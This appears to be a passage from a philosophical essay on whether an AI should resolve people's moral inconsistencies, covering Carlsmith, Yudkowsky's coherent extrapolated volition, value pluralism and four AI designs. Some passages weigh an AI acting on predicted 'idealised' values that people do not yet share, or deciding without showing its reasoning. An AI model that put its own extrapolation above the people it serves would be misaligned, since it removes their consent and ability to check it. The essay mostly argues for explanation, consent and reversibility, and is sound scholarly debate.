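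Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her considers it a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. Her ideal self may be an altruist or an egoist depending on whether it has read the book. If her values just are whatever ideal reflection produces, she has no independent standard for deciding whether that reflection should include reading it.

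Yudkowsky's method of starting from the present person and repeating the question avoids outright circularity. But someone must still choose the first step, and an altruist might become an egoist through a series of small steps that each seemed reasonable.

One reply is that different procedures might converge on the same values, but nobody has shown that they would. A better reply is that they need only agree on some things. A person's possible ideal selves might disagree about a lot even if none of them wanted to spend a lifetime torturing cats. An AI could act where nearly all reasonable procedures gave the same answer and leave everything else to the person. In the example, it might settle one of the man's five pairs and leave the other four alone. This fits Yudkowsky's view that distant selves should mainly be able to forbid things, though it leaves the AI with much less to do.

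Defenders can also say that an AI needs only a better guide than a person's present impulses, not a perfect definition of that person's values. Carlsmith accepts that these are different standards. He would treat a person's ideal selves as advisers, but he objects to giving them the final word.

### Conflicts worth keeping

Pluralists about value object to the aim of resolving people's moral inconsistencies. If several things matter in their own right and have no fixed ranking, as Ross thought was true of moral principles, then a person who feels torn may be seeing the situation accurately. Sartre's student was torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He would not understand his position any better if an AI persuaded him that his mother had no claim on him.

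W. Russell Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that language models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". He is writing mainly about disagreement between people, where a single moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values. An AI could also hide a conflict within one person. It might tell the student that he values both family and country and is looking for a balance, which sounds wise but hides that he has to abandon one of them.

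People have to act even when their values conflict. The student must stay or go, and a hospital with one kidney must give it to somebody. People can make these choices without resolving the conflict. Someone who breaks a promise to prevent a serious harm, for example, can still owe an apology, and she need not conclude that promises matter less than she thought.

Pluralism also does not justify plain contradictions. Marcus's test helps to distinguish these from conflicts between values. Peace would have removed the student's conflict, but no change in circumstances would make the man's lies harmless and his sister's exactly similar lies wrong. The test is less useful when people disagree about whether two cases are similar, as they may about a father's fraud and a stranger's.

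### Reaching one's own views

Even a correct moral view may be worth less to someone who took it from a machine without understanding the reasons for it. Yudkowsky shares this concern. He would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match humanity's extrapolated volition, because he needs to make his own decisions in order to grow up. He therefore thinks the AI should help without arguing with people or even showing its reasoning, so that they go on inventing their own philosophies. Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant instead discusses everything with people and leaves every decision to them. An AI that stays silent is less likely to do people's thinking for them, but they can't check its reasoning and may have to live under decisions that are never explained to them.

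The autonomy objection has limits. People take most of their first moral views from parents, teachers and friends, and can later make those views their own. Other people's interests matter too. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race may benefit from working out for himself why this is wrong, but the applicants should not have to wait until he does. The objection is therefore strongest when a view mostly affects the person who holds it.

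### Does present approval matter?

All these objections give some authority to people's current views, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Much of it would horrify them, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. If later generations had needed their approval, their prejudices would have prevailed. Neuman likewise treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, not as the final standard, because preferences can rest on misinformation or adapt to oppression.

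This is a good argument against making present endorsement decisive, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. The example is persuasive because modern readers already agree with the later view about interracial marriage. People in a much worse future might be just as confident that their views were better than ours. Anyone can also claim that others would agree with them if they were wiser, and present disapproval is one of the few checks on that claim available before the change happens.

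Approving of an outcome is also different from authorising a procedure. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still agree to an operation, as long as she knows roughly what the operation is for and can refuse it. Someone could similarly authorise an AI to act on conclusions they don't yet share, within limits they had set. Their consent would give the AI permission to act, but it wouldn't show that the conclusions were right.

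Coherent extrapolated volition would affect everyone, but Yudkowsky considers a check much weaker than general consent. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The judge could not adjust the procedure, because anyone who kept adjusting it until they liked the result would be imposing their own views on humanity. For the same reason, Yudkowsky refuses to build in a list of rights. If he wrote down ten, he says, he would get at least three wrong. He admits that without such protections a large majority might vote to exclude a minority, even after extrapolation. Requiring one judge's approval seems to give that minority little protection.

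### Four designs

A designer can avoid some of these problems by giving the AI a smaller role, which depends on fewer of the four assumptions.

| Design | What people must want or accept | What else the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only point out inconsistencies | Knowing about them | Good judgment about which cases are alike |
| Offer several resolutions | Help with choosing | A fair selection of options, including leaving things as they are |
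| Keep conflicts open | Living with unresolved questions | A way to tell conflicts from contradictions, and to act when a decision cannot wait |
| Act on extrapolated values | All four assumptions | Accurate predictions and a defensible way of idealising people |

In the hospital administrator's case, the second design would vary the order of her options. The third would record that she weighs both equal treatment and the years of life a patient stands to gain, and would refer close cases back to her. None of the first three designs requires reflection to have a single end point, because she decides when to stop reflecting.

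A cautious version of the fourth design could use its prediction of her views only to object. If she were about to adopt a rule that it expected her to regret, it would explain its objection and ask her to wait. A wrong prediction would delay her, but if it were built into the waiting list, a patient could lose the kidney.

She could also authorise the AI to act for her only at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, where she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. Unlike most claims about idealised values, this one is easy to test, because the AI can explain its conclusion before acting and see whether she agrees. Her agreement would not prove the conclusion right, so she would also need to be able to reverse the rule later. At a medium distance, the AI would first have to educate her and argue with her, perhaps for years, so it would help produce the agreement it was looking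 for.
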